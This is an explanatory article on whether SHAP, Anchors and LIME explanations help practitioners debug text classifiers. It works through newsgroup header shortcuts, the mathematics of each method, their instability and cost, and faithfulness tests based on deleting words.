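# Do SHAP and Anchors help practitioners debug text classifiers? Testing explanations by the performance of the retrained model

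## What does it mean to debug a text classifier with explanations?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and non-spam email or positive and negative product reviews. People can write the sorting rules by hand, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* that such rules break easily when the data change. The usual method is supervised learning, in which people label a collection of documents with the correct categories and an algorithm learns from those examples how to label new ones. When the resulting classifier makes mistakes, its developer has no handwritten rule to correct. Developers therefore turn to explanation methods such as SHAP and Anchors, which pick out the words behind a single prediction, hoping to see what went wrong and fix it.

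### A classifier that depends on message headers

A standard practice dataset for this work is 20 Newsgroups, about 18,000 messages from twenty online discussion groups. The task is to tell from a message which group it came from. The messages look like emails. Above the text stands a block of header lines, and a typical one, which scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* prints in full, has a subject line beginning "Re:" and a line labelled "NNTP-Posting-Host" that gives the sender's machine. (scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning.)

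Suppose a developer wants to separate the atheism group from the Christianity group. One of the simplest learning algorithms, naive Bayes, does little more than count. It treats each message as a bag of words and ignores their order. For every word w and category c, it estimates how common the word is in that category:

P(w | c) = (count of w in c + 1) / (number of words in c + size of the vocabulary)

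Without the added 1, a word that never occurred in a category would make the whole estimate zero. To classify a new message, the algorithm starts with the logarithm of each category's share of the training documents, adds log P(w | c) for every word in the message, and returns the category with the highest total.

Suppose "Posting" occurs 99 times in the atheism messages and once in the Christianity messages, and both groups contain the same number of words. The word then favors atheism by (99 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 50 to 1, regardless of what the message argues. The calculation treats a header word like "Posting" the same way as a word about religion.

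These counts are invented, but the real ones are about as lopsided. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine, which is more flexible than naive Bayes, on the same two subjects. "Posting" appeared in 22% of their training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Their explanation of one of the classifier's predictions included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

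Ordinary testing does not catch this. Developers split their labelled documents into training data for the algorithm to learn from, validation data for comparing versions and settings, and test data for a final score. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in its machine-learning course, recommends testing on different examples from the training ones because that is stronger proof of a model's fitness. But test data often come from the same corpus as the training data, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026). A test message from the same newsgroup therefore has the same kind of header. The classifier that Ribeiro and his co-authors trained scored 94.0% on held-out newsgroup messages. They then downloaded 819 web pages on each of the two subjects, and on those it scored 57.3%, when random guessing would score 50%. The web pages are a shifted test set, which means test data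 from a different source, where the header words no longer help.

Retraining means running the learning algorithm again after a change, usually to the data. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand. Its score on newsgroup messages fell from 94.0% to 88.6%, but its score on web pages rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. A developer who saw only the newsgroup scores would therefore have rejected the better model.

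Removing such material does not always improve a classifier, though. In scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a naive Bayes classifier for four of the groups starts with an F-score of 0.88 (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of messages placed in a category that belong there with the share of the category's messages that the classifier found). Stripping headers, signatures and quoted replies from the test messages lowers the score to 0.77. Stripping the training messages as well and retraining leaves it at 0.77. Retraining removed the bad clues but did not make the model better at recognizing topics, at least in test messages from the same newsgroups.

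### Bugs and where they come from

In ordinary software, a bug is a mistake in the code, but the newsgroup classifier's code may have no mistakes. Some machine-learning researchers still use "bug" only for implementation errors, while others use it for any especially damaging or inexplicable test error. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of fifteen studies in natural language processing, defines a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. For judging a retrained model, it is more useful to define a bug slightly more narrowly, as a learned pattern that harms performance where people will use the model.

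"Debugging" is used just as loosely. Some researchers use it to mean finding the cause of an error, while Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also require a fix, or at least a mitigation. The stricter sense is the useful one here. Under it, finding a bug such as "Posting" doesn't count as debugging if the edit that follows leaves the model as bad as before.

The header words are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. Shortcuts are the best-studied source of bugs in text classifiers, and 20 Newsgroups has so many that five of the fifteen surveyed studies used it. Even punctuation can be a shortcut, because the regular writers in a group have their own punctuation habits.

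Wrong labels can instead make a classifier underrate relevant words. If somebody labels a batch of Christianity messages as atheism, the word counts shift, and the classifier learns that "Jesus" is weaker evidence of Christianity than it is. Researchers often create this bug on purpose. In one of the surveyed studies, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of the training data. Too little data has an effect closer to that of a shortcut, because in a training set of twenty messages an irrelevant word can correlate with one category by chance.

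The remaining source of error is a change in where the texts come from. Newsgroup members and people who write web pages write differently, so a classifier trained on newsgroup posts can do badly on web pages even if it never used the headers. The change also exposes shortcuts that were harmless while the texts still came from newsgroups.

These bugs need different repairs. Striking out "Posting" removes the shortcut, but it cannot correct a mislabelled message or teach the classifier words it has never seen. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni observe that confirming or removing what a model has learned is easier than adding new knowledge, which may not show up in an explanation.

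They also repeat a complaint from a 2020 tutorial by Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh that the bugs in these studies are often too easy, because simple preprocessing would have removed them. The header example is open to this complaint, since scikit-learn has an option that strips the headers when the data load, and using it doesn't require an explanation method. The option is far from perfect, however, and the bugs that remain without the headers are harder to remove. In scikit-learn's four-group example, the five strongest words for atheism include "keith" and "caltech", because a regular poster called Keith wrote from a Caltech address and other members kept quoting him. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise found that with the headers gone their classifier picked up the names of prolific posters, which a general-purpose filter would not recognize.

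### Local and global explanations

A local explanation describes why a model made one prediction, for example "The model classified this message as atheism mainly because of 'Posting', 'Host' and 'Re'." A global explanation, such as a list of the strongest words for each newsgroup, describes how the model behaves in general. In their basic form, SHAP and Anchors give local explanations.

A global list can help people find bugs because it covers the whole model at once. It works well for naive Bayes, where each word has one weight per category and anyone can print the largest weights. A neural network has no such list, and any summary of it short enough to read leaves a lot out. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of FIND, a debugging tool they had built with Lucia Specia that offers only global explanations. It helped more with a glaring bug, gender bias in an abusive-language detector,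 than with the subtler effects of moving a review classifier from one type of product to another.

Local explanations can show the finer detail, but they take a lot of work to read, because each covers a single document and nobody reads thousands of them. If a shortcut word appears in 22% of messages, as "Posting" did, a person who reads the explanations of ten random messages has about a 92% chance of seeing it. If the word appears in 1% of messages, the chance is under 10%. Both figures make the generous assumption that the explanation lists the word every time it occurs. The choice of documents therefore matters a great deal. Some researchers explain only the wrong predictions on the validation data, while others pick a small set of documents whose explanations overlap as little as possible.

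Even so, thirteen of the fifteen surveyed studies used local explanations, alone or with global ones. *Talking Back* (2025), a more recent paper on human input to AI systems, also treats local explanations as the most common kind. It describes users who accept, reject, rate or amend an explanation of a single decision.

### Explain, collect feedback, update

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this activity explanation-based human debugging and describe it as a three-step loop. A person sees explanations of the model's predictions, the person gives feedback, and the developers use it to update the model.

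With the newsgroup classifier, the developer might open a message that the classifier has assigned to atheism and see "Posting" and "Host" among the highlighted words. She knows that neither has anything to do with religion, so she marks both as irrelevant. Marking words is the most common form of feedback in text classification, but a person can also adjust a word's importance score, correct the label of a training message, or write out a rule for how the model should have reasoned. The feedback is then used to update the model, and the studies do this in different ways even though they share a vocabulary.

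- Where the model is transparent, someone can change its weights directly. Smith-Renner and colleagues raised a word's weight by 20% for the category it supported and cut it by 20% for the other. This is fast and needs no retraining, but the surveyors could see no clear reason why 20% was the right amount.
- Developers can also intervene in the training process, for instance by disabling some of the features that the model has learned and training it again on the rest.
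- Or they can change the training data and retrain. This works with any classifier, however complicated, and eleven of the fifteen studies did it, some in combination with another kind of update.

The retraining test deals mostly with the last of these. A training-data edit means adding, removing, rewriting or relabelling training examples. A blacklist is a list of words the classifier may not use. It has a similar purpose but takes less work, because the person only has to name the words.

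This kind of debugging requires training data that somebody can edit. In zero-shot classification, a language model assigns categories without any labelled examples for the task (Ross, 2025), so the developer has none to correct. A language model fine-tuned on labelled documents can be debugged this way, but only two of the fifteen studies had tried one by 2021, and most of the early evidence comes from simpler classifiers.

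The developer can repeat this loop. After they ban the header words and retrain, the next explanations may show "keith" and "caltech", which earlier explanations left out because the header words were stronger clues. But corrections that each look right for one prediction can together make the model worse, a risk known as local decision pitfalls. For example, the word "god" is strong evidence for more than one of the newsgroups. A developer who keeps seeing it in misclassified messages might ban it, even though it helps the model classify hundreds of other messages correctly.

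Debugging also involves two roles, the person who gives the feedback and the developer who trains the model. For example, a doctor might give feedback on a medical records classifier that an engineer trains. Practitioners, meaning people who build or maintain classifiers as part of their work, often fill both roles. Many experiments have instead recruited crowd workers to give the feedback, and four of the fifteen studies simulated it.

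Some work on the feedback step also measures its effect on the person giving the feedback. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) let one group of participants click on words to correct the highlights behind a text classifier's decision, and examined whether this changed their trust in the system and how accurate they thought it was. Both are reasonable to study, but a person can trust a classifier more even when it has not improved.

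### Who uses explanations, and for what

In practice, debugging was the main use of explanations, though they are better known as a way to tell people why a machine refused them a loan. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of these struggled to work out why their models did badly on certain inputs. The other thirty or so described explanation methods in use. The most common users were the organisations' own machine-learning engineers, who wanted to check what a model had learned before releasing it. The most common technique was to score the importance of each input feature, usually with Shapley values, the game-theory concept behind SHAP. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global method.

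The interviews are now old, and their sample was never representative. Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit concerned with good practice in the field, and many of the models handled tables or images instead of text. Still, the interviews document the habit of debugging with explanations, and they show that organisations generally judged an explanation by whether it agreed with domain experts. An engineer who sees sensible words highlighted is reassured, and one who sees "Posting" highlighted looks for a problem, but neither reaction shows that the engineer will end up with a better classifier.

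Research had not settled this either. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that most studies compared a model's performance before and after debugging, or compared several configurations of the researchers' own system. A gain after debugging shows that people improved the model, but not that the explanations helped them, because anyone who reads a few dozen raw newsgroup messages may well notice the headers unaided and strike out the same words. Testing whether the explanations helped requires a second group that does the same task on the same data without them, and a score for what both groups produce. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines that score, for debugging, as the test performance of the debugged model, so the question becomes whether people who see explanations produce better retrained models than people who do not.

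## How do SHAP and Anchors explain one prediction?

SHAP and Anchors both explain a prediction by changing the text and recording how the classifier's output changes. Neither needs access to the classifier's inner workings, so a developer can use them on both naive Bayes and a neural network. SHAP uses the probability that the classifier gives to a category and returns a number for every word, while Anchors uses only the predicted category and returns a small set of words.

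A review containing the phrase "not bad" brings out the difference. Suppose a classifier estimates how likely a review is to be positive, and only these two words affect its output:

| Words left in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "not" only | 0.40 |
| "bad" only | 0.10 |
| both | 0.80 |

Either word alone makes the review look negative, but together they make it look positive. These probabilities are invented, though real classifiers do learn such combinations. The paper that introduced Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a neural network that classified "This movie is not bad." as positive because of the same two words.

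### SHAP values

The full review scores 0.80 and the review without either word scores 0.50, so the two words together account for a rise of 0.30. The share credited to "not" depends on which word is added first. Adding "not" first lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40, but adding it after "bad" raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.80. In 1953, while working on how to divide winnings that players had earned jointly, Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each player's contribution over all possible orders.

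Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea (the name stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations). In a text with n different words, the SHAP value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S is a set of words that does not include i, and |S| is the number of words in it. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. f(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when word i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the words before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the words after it, and n! orders in total.

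Two words have only two orders, so the calculation for "not bad" is short:

- "not": (−0.10 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.30
- "bad": (0.40 − 0.40) / 2 = 0

The two values add up to 0.30, the full rise. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they prove that only Shapley values combine it with two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's value cannot go down.

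The proof covers only explanations that add up one number per feature. It does not show that a sum is a good way to describe "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

### What it means to remove a word

The formula needs the classifier's output for every subset of the words, but most classifiers cannot take a text with gaps. Lundberg and Lee therefore define f(S) as the average output over inputs that share the words in S. Computing that average exactly is rarely practical, so programs approximate it. They can fill the gaps with values from other training examples, which treats the features as independent, or set each missing feature to its average. With text, they can also delete the missing words or replace them with a placeholder.

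This choice affects the SHAP values. For a linear classifier with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. In the newsgroup example, the word "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages. Suppose its presence adds 2 to the score for atheism. Its SHAP value is then 2 × (1 − 0.22) = 1.56 in a message that contains it and 2 × (0 − 0.22) = −0.44 in one that does not, so the absence of "Posting" counts as evidence against atheism.

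If removing a word means deleting it, the message with "Posting" gets the full 2 and the message without it gets 0, because there is no word to delete. Both versions satisfy the Shapley formula. An editor deciding which words to cut will probably find deletion easier to follow, since it gives credit only to words in the message.

Deletion has a drawback too, because it produces texts unlike any in the training data. A classifier that uses the context of words may classify these texts oddly. This affects a bag-of-words classifier less because it ignores word order.

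### Why SHAP has to estimate

A text with n different words has 2ⁿ subsets of words. This is about a million for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100, so programs evaluate only a sample of the subsets.

The simplest approach is to draw random orders, add the words one by one in each order, and average the changes. The result has sampling error. In the "not bad" example, adding "bad" makes a change of +0.40 or −0.40, depending on the order, and the exact average is 0. An average over 100 random orders would usually fall between −0.08 and 0.08.

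Kernel SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, makes better use of each call to the classifier. It draws subsets of the words, records the output for each, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per word. A subset of k words gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of different subsets of that size. The weight is largest for subsets that contain very few of the words or nearly all of them. In a text of ten words, a subset with one word counts 70 times as much as a subset with five. The empty text and the full text get infinite weight, which forces the coefficients to add up to the difference between their scores.

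With these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the "not bad" example, the closest fit to the two one-word texts would be −0.10 for "not" and −0.40 for "bad". These add up to −0.50, but the total has to be 0.30, so the regression raises each coefficient by 0.40. That gives 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad", as before.

SHAP values are easier to compute for some classifiers. A linear classifier needs no sampling because its SHAP values can be calculated directly from its weights. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee also describe Deep SHAP, which calculates values for the network's simple components and combines them layer by layer. It is faster than Kernel SHAP but relies on more approximations.

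### Anchors

An anchor is a small set of words whose presence almost always keeps the prediction the same when the rest of the text changes. To test a candidate, the program makes altered copies of the text that keep the candidate's words and change some of the others. The candidate's precision is the probability that an altered copy stays in the original category:

prec(A) = P( category of z = category of x, given that z contains A )

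Here A is the candidate, x is the original text and z is an altered copy. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. Because the program sees only a sample of the possible copies, it cannot know the precision exactly, so the full requirement also includes a confidence level:

P( prec(A) ≥ 0.95 ) ≥ 1 − δ

*Anchors* sets δ to 0.05 in its experiments, so the confidence level is 95%, the same figure as the precision threshold. To meet the precision threshold, the classifier must keep its prediction on at least 95% of the altered copies. The confidence level limits the risk that sampling leads the program to accept a candidate whose true precision is lower. Candidates close to the threshold need many samples. By the usual approximation, it takes roughly a thousand copies to establish that a precision of 0.96 is above 0.95.

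Suppose the program drops each word outside the candidate half the time. If the candidate is "not", half of the copies contain "bad", score 0.80 and are positive. The other half score 0.40 and are negative, so the precision is 0.5. If the candidate is "bad", the copies score 0.80 or 0.10, and the precision is again 0.5. If the candidate is the pair, every copy contains both words and scores 0.80, so the precision is 1.0 and Anchors returns "not" and "bad" together.

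A longer text has too many possible anchors to test them all, so the program builds an anchor one word at a time. It starts with no words and treats each word it could add as a candidate. It keeps a range of plausible precisions for each candidate and tests more copies for only two at a time: the one with the highest estimate and, among the others, the one whose range reaches highest. It stops testing when the candidate with the highest estimate is clearly the best or close enough to the best. It then adds another word to that candidate in the same way, until a candidate meets the requirement.

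A search that keeps only one candidate at each step cannot undo a poor early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates at each step. If several of the anchors it finds meet the requirement, the search returns the one with the highest coverage.

Coverage has two meanings in this literature. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the probability that the anchor applies to an altered copy of the text. If the program drops each word half the time, any pair of words has a coverage of 1/4, however rare the pair is in real reviews. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, define coverage as the share of documents in the collection that contain the anchor. This figure is more useful for debugging, and anyone with the training data can count it. They also point out that the standard software for text looks by default for the shortest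 anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage. Coverage can take a lot of computation, and short anchors tend to apply more often.

The paper and the software also differ in how they alter the text. In the paper, the program replaces words with similar words of the same part of speech, so the copies stay readable. The standard software gives each word outside the candidate a 1/2 probability of being replaced with the placeholder "UNK". For a bag-of-words classifier that has never seen "UNK", this has the same effect as deleting the word. An optional setting uses a language model to fill the gaps. When Lopardo and colleagues tried it on 50 restaurant reviews, it took ten times as long and gave longer anchors.

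When the altered versions of a review are made only by deleting words, even a precision of 1.0 doesn't show how the classifier treats words that weren't in the original. The classifier might well label "not just bad but awful" negative, but deleting words from "This movie is not bad" can never produce that phrase. An anchor is a rule about altered versions of one text, and it may not hold for other texts that contain the same words.

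### What an editor sees

For the "not bad" review, SHAP gives a ranked list of single words, with "not" at 0.30 and "bad" at 0. Deleting "bad" would cut the probability from 0.80 to 0.40 and make the prediction negative, but its score is 0 because SHAP averages two large effects that cancel out. An editor could easily conclude from the 0 that "bad" has no effect on this prediction. The list also makes "not" look like a positive word, although a review with "not" and without "bad" scores lower than a review with neither. Ribeiro and colleagues raise the same objection to word weights. A reader who sees that "not" helped in "not bad" may also expect it to help in "not good".

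Anchors avoids both mistakes because it gives a combination of words and, with a count of the documents that contain it, a measure of how often that combination applies. But the anchor does not show how strongly each word affects the prediction or in which direction, so an editor cannot tell from it that "bad" on its own would lower the probability to 0.10. It is also less convenient for writing a blacklist, because a blacklist bans single words and this anchor is a pair.

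Anchors has a different weakness when a text contains several clues that are each enough for the prediction. Suppose a newsgroup message contains both "Posting" and "Host", and the classifier gives atheism a probability of 1 if a message contains either word and 0 if it contains neither. The Shapley formula gives each word 0.5, so both appear in SHAP's list. But each word alone has a precision of 1.0, so Anchors returns only one of them. An editor who bans only that word will leave the other in place.

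SHAP's list is therefore safer to rely on for finding shortcuts like these, while Anchors is better at showing words that affect the prediction only in combination. Which of these matters more depends on the classifier's bugs, which the person debugging it does not know in advance.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier in 2016, is older than SHAP and Anchors, and much of the evidence on debugging concerns it. LIME makes many copies of the text (5,000 by default), deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's probability for every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that have lost few words. The explanation is a short list of words with their coefficients in this model. A positive coefficient means the word tends to raise the probability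 of the category. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model in much the same way, but LIME weights the copies by a rule of thumb, so its coefficients generally differ from SHAP values and need not add up to the prediction.

### How the methods behave on simple classifiers

We know exactly which words an explanation should contain when the classifier is very simple, but not when it is a neural network. Mathematicians have therefore worked out what Anchors and LIME return for very simple classifiers. Lopardo and colleagues did this for Anchors under three assumptions. The classifier receives TF-IDF features, which are word counts multiplied by a factor that is higher for rare words. The program replaces words with a placeholder, and it checks every possible anchor instead of using the faster beam search.

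Some of their results are reassuring. If a classifier ignores a word, the exhaustive search never puts that word in an anchor. For a linear classifier, they prove that the anchor contains only words that support the prediction, under mild conditions and using an approximation of the precision. The search adds words in order of how much one occurrence raises the classifier's score, starting with the largest increase, until the anchor is precise enough. Experiments with neural networks, which estimated each word's effect on the score from the network's gradient, gave similar results.

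Anchors can also leave out a word that the classifier requires. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words, but if the review has five copies of "very", it returns only "good". This happens because Anchors drops each occurrence of a word independently. The chance of dropping all five copies is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so "good" alone has a precision of about 97% and passes the threshold. With four copies the chance is about 6%, so "good" alone falls short and the anchor must include "very". Tests with the standard software confirmed this, with some variation between runs.

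A word can therefore be left out of an anchor because it occurs too often. This could matter for debugging, since a poster's name may appear in the header, the signature and several quoted replies of the same message.

LIME does not have this problem, because it deletes every occurrence of a word at once. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) prove that when a rule requires several words, LIME gives each of them the same large coefficient and gives the other words coefficients close to zero, if it draws enough copies. For a linear classifier, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to its contribution to the score.

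In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) compare Anchors with LIME. One of their classifiers labels a review positive if it contains "good" or both "not" and "bad". Given a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", because a one-word rule is shorter than a two-word rule. LIME gave "good" the highest coefficient and gave "not" and "bad" smaller, equal ones. The Shapley formula produces the same ranking, with 2/3 for "good" and 1/6 each for "not" and "bad".

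They also trained linear classifiers on three sets of reviews and scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped with the words that contributed most to the prediction. Anchors scored 0.67 on short restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on IMDB film reviews, and LIME did better overall. The comparison favors LIME because Anchors looks for words that are sufficient for the prediction, which need not be the most important ones. But someone looking for shortcuts usually needs to find the most important words.

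The classifier's confidence partly explains the low scores on longer reviews. In a similar experiment, Lopardo and colleagues found an overlap of 0.35 on all the positive Yelp predictions but 0.80 on those where the classifier's probability was below 0.75. When a classifier is very confident, many words are each enough to preserve the prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) note in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the official software is not designed to find the best anchor and picks one at random when several qualify. A strong shortcut tends to make a classifier confident, so the anchors for such predictions may often miss the strongest words.

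### Unstable explanations

All of these methods rely on random sampling, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. An editor who sees only one run cannot tell whether a word appears in the explanation by chance.

Anchors is less stable on longer texts. Lopardo and colleagues ran it ten times on each of a set of restaurant reviews averaging 11 words. For half of the reviews, the anchor's overlap with the words that mattered most was the same in every run. On Yelp reviews, which averaged 133 words, the software gave quite different anchors for the same review and classifier. It also sometimes included words that the classifier ignored. In one test, "indie" had a weight of zero but appeared in four of the anchors. The exhaustive search cannot include such a word, so they attribute the error to the faster search that the software uses.

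LIME's output also depends on a setting called the bandwidth, which controls how sharply a copy's weight falls as more of its words are deleted. At the default of 0.25, a copy with half of its words deleted counts about half as much as the intact text. At 0.1, it counts only about 1% as much. In one review that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. An editor could therefore read the same word as evidence for or against a category, depending on a setting she has probably never checked.

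Drawing more copies reduces the random variation but doesn't change the effect of the bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, but their proof requires a number of copies that grows with the ninth power of the number of different words. For 30 words, that factor alone is about 20 trillion. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, and in their experiments 5,000 copies gave coefficients close to the theoretical values for reviews of about 30 different words. The proof doesn't guarantee that 5,000 copies are enough for longer texts.

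There is less evidence on SHAP. Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times at each sample size and found that Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy to the older sampling method with fewer calls to the classifier. But they tested it on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one with 100, not on text. For a long message, the variation in SHAP values between runs will depend on the classifier and the number of subsets the program draws.

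An anchor can also be stable but of little use. If a prediction is close to the boundary between two categories, almost any change will flip it, so only a very long anchor can keep it the same. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an income classifier that gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor had nine conditions, including his age, race, marital status and occupation. A reader learns little from it except that the prediction was close, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be the better choice in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute lists failure to find a suitable rule among the method's limitations, although the search can always fall back on an anchor that contains the entire text, which is no help to an editor.

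### Computing cost

The time needed to explain a prediction depends mainly on how often the program has to call the classifier. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016 to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. Anchors took between a few seconds and a few minutes to explain most of the predictions that Ribeiro and colleagues gave it.

Anchors takes much longer to explain longer texts. Lopardo and Garreau measured an average of 0.19 seconds for a restaurant review, 3.83 seconds for a Yelp review and 33.87 seconds for an IMDB review. LIME was faster overall. The standard deviation for IMDB was 165 seconds, so a few reviews must have taken many minutes. At the average speed, explaining 100 IMDB reviews would take almost an hour.

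An hour is tolerable if a developer computes the explanations once and reads them later. It is more of a nuisance during debugging, because retraining produces a new classifier that the old explanations no longer describe. A developer who wants new anchors after every round of edits has to wait each time, explain fewer examples, or accept a lower standard of precision.

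## Why is there no answer key for explanations, and what do other tests show?

Grading a spam filter is easy because people can label emails themselves and count how often the filter's labels match theirs. Grading an explanation the same way would require a list of the words the classifier relied on, and nobody has that list for a neural network. Zhou and Shah (2022) point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that this problem is inherent, because people ask for an explanation when they don't know how the model reached its prediction, so they have nothing to check the explanation against.

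The lack of an answer key matters more because explanation methods can disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to the same film-review sentence and the same classifier, which was built on the pre-trained neural network BERT. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, another gave it a middling score, and the other two, including LIME, gave it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with good reviews could not tell from these scores whether the sentence supports that suspicion.

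Some disagreement between SHAP and Anchors is legitimate. They define importance differently, so they can list different words and both be correct by their own definitions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

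Without an answer key, people can mark the words that justify each label, and an explanation can be scored by how many of those words it contains. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that this score measures only plausibility. For debugging, it can also rank explanations in the wrong order. A person who marks the evidence for atheism in a newsgroup message will pick words about belief and never "Posting". An explanation that lists "Posting" and "Host" would therefore score zero, even though it reveals the bug. An explanation that hides the bug by listing "god" and omitting the header words would score well.

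Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, measured both qualities. They trained two neural networks, BERT and BART, to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. People had already marked the important words for both tasks. The researchers then scored individual words with Shapley values and two other methods. The resulting explanations, including those from Shapley values, often matched the human marks less well than randomly chosen words did, but they always beat random words in a test of faithfulness. Sun and colleagues conclude that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to users.

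The tasks probably widened the gap, because both depend on matching a phrase in one text with a phrase in another, which a list of single words cannot show. Explanations made of phrase pairs agreed better with the human marks but did worse on the same faithfulness test.

### Deleting the important words

That test, like most tests of faithfulness, works by deletion. If an explanation has found the words that matter, deleting them should change the prediction a lot. The most common version deletes the words one after another, starting with the most important, and averages the drop in the classifier's output:

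comprehensiveness = Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its l top words) ] / (L + 1)

Here x is the text, L is the number of words in it, f is the probability of the predicted category, and the sum runs from l = 0 to l = L. A higher value is better. A related measure, sufficiency, starts from an empty text and adds the words back in the same order. It averages the remaining difference from the original output, so a lower value is better.

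In the "not bad" review, SHAP ranks "not" (0.30) above "bad" (0). Deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10, and deleting both words leaves it at 0.50. The drops are 0 with nothing deleted, 0.70 with "not" deleted and 0.30 with both deleted, so the comprehensiveness, which is their average, is 0.33. The opposite ranking gives drops of 0, 0.40 and 0.30, which average 0.23, so SHAP has the better of the two possible rankings. But the misleading 0 for "bad" doesn't lower SHAP's score, because the measure uses only the ranking.

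Zhou and Shah ran this test on a film-review sentence classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Comprehensiveness was 0.61 for SHAP, 0.68 for LIME and 0.22 for random rankings. Sufficiency was about 0.03 for both methods and 0.21 for random rankings. Both methods therefore found words that affected this classifier.

Deleting words produces unnatural texts, so when the classifier's output changes, the cause may be the loss of an important word or the broken sentence that remains. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, faced this problem with three classifiers that distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones. Such a detector may treat a missing word as evidence of a human writer.

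Masking ten words in each document that the detectors had classified correctly reduced accuracy by 50.4 points when SHAP chose the words, 46.9 when LIME did, 28.3 when Anchors did and 51.2 when the words were random. Either SHAP had found nothing useful in these documents, or masking any ten words was enough to disrupt the detectors, and this test cannot show which.

Another reason for the low Anchors figure is that an anchor is sufficient for the prediction but may not be necessary, so deleting it may not change the prediction. Suppose "Posting" and "Host" are each enough for the classifier to predict atheism, and the anchor is "Posting". If "Posting" is deleted, the prediction stays the same because "Host" is still there, so a correct anchor fails the deletion test. Schoenegger and colleagues make the same point about their comparison. Oddly, Anchors had a perfect score on the predictions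 that the detectors had initially got wrong, but there were only 105 of these, compared with 810 correct ones.

### Explanations built to score well

Zhou and Shah raised a more basic objection. Computing the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of any ranking requires only the classifier and the text, so a program can search for the ranking with the best score. Zhou and Shah call a measure solvable if such a search is possible, and they built a program that does this search.

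Like Anchors, the program uses a beam search. It builds rankings one word at a time, starting with the most important, and keeps the best 100 at each step. Its explanations scored 0.74 on comprehensiveness and 0.02 on sufficiency, better than SHAP and LIME on both. The search took 4.4 seconds per text, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one ranking at each step still beat LIME and took 0.4 seconds.

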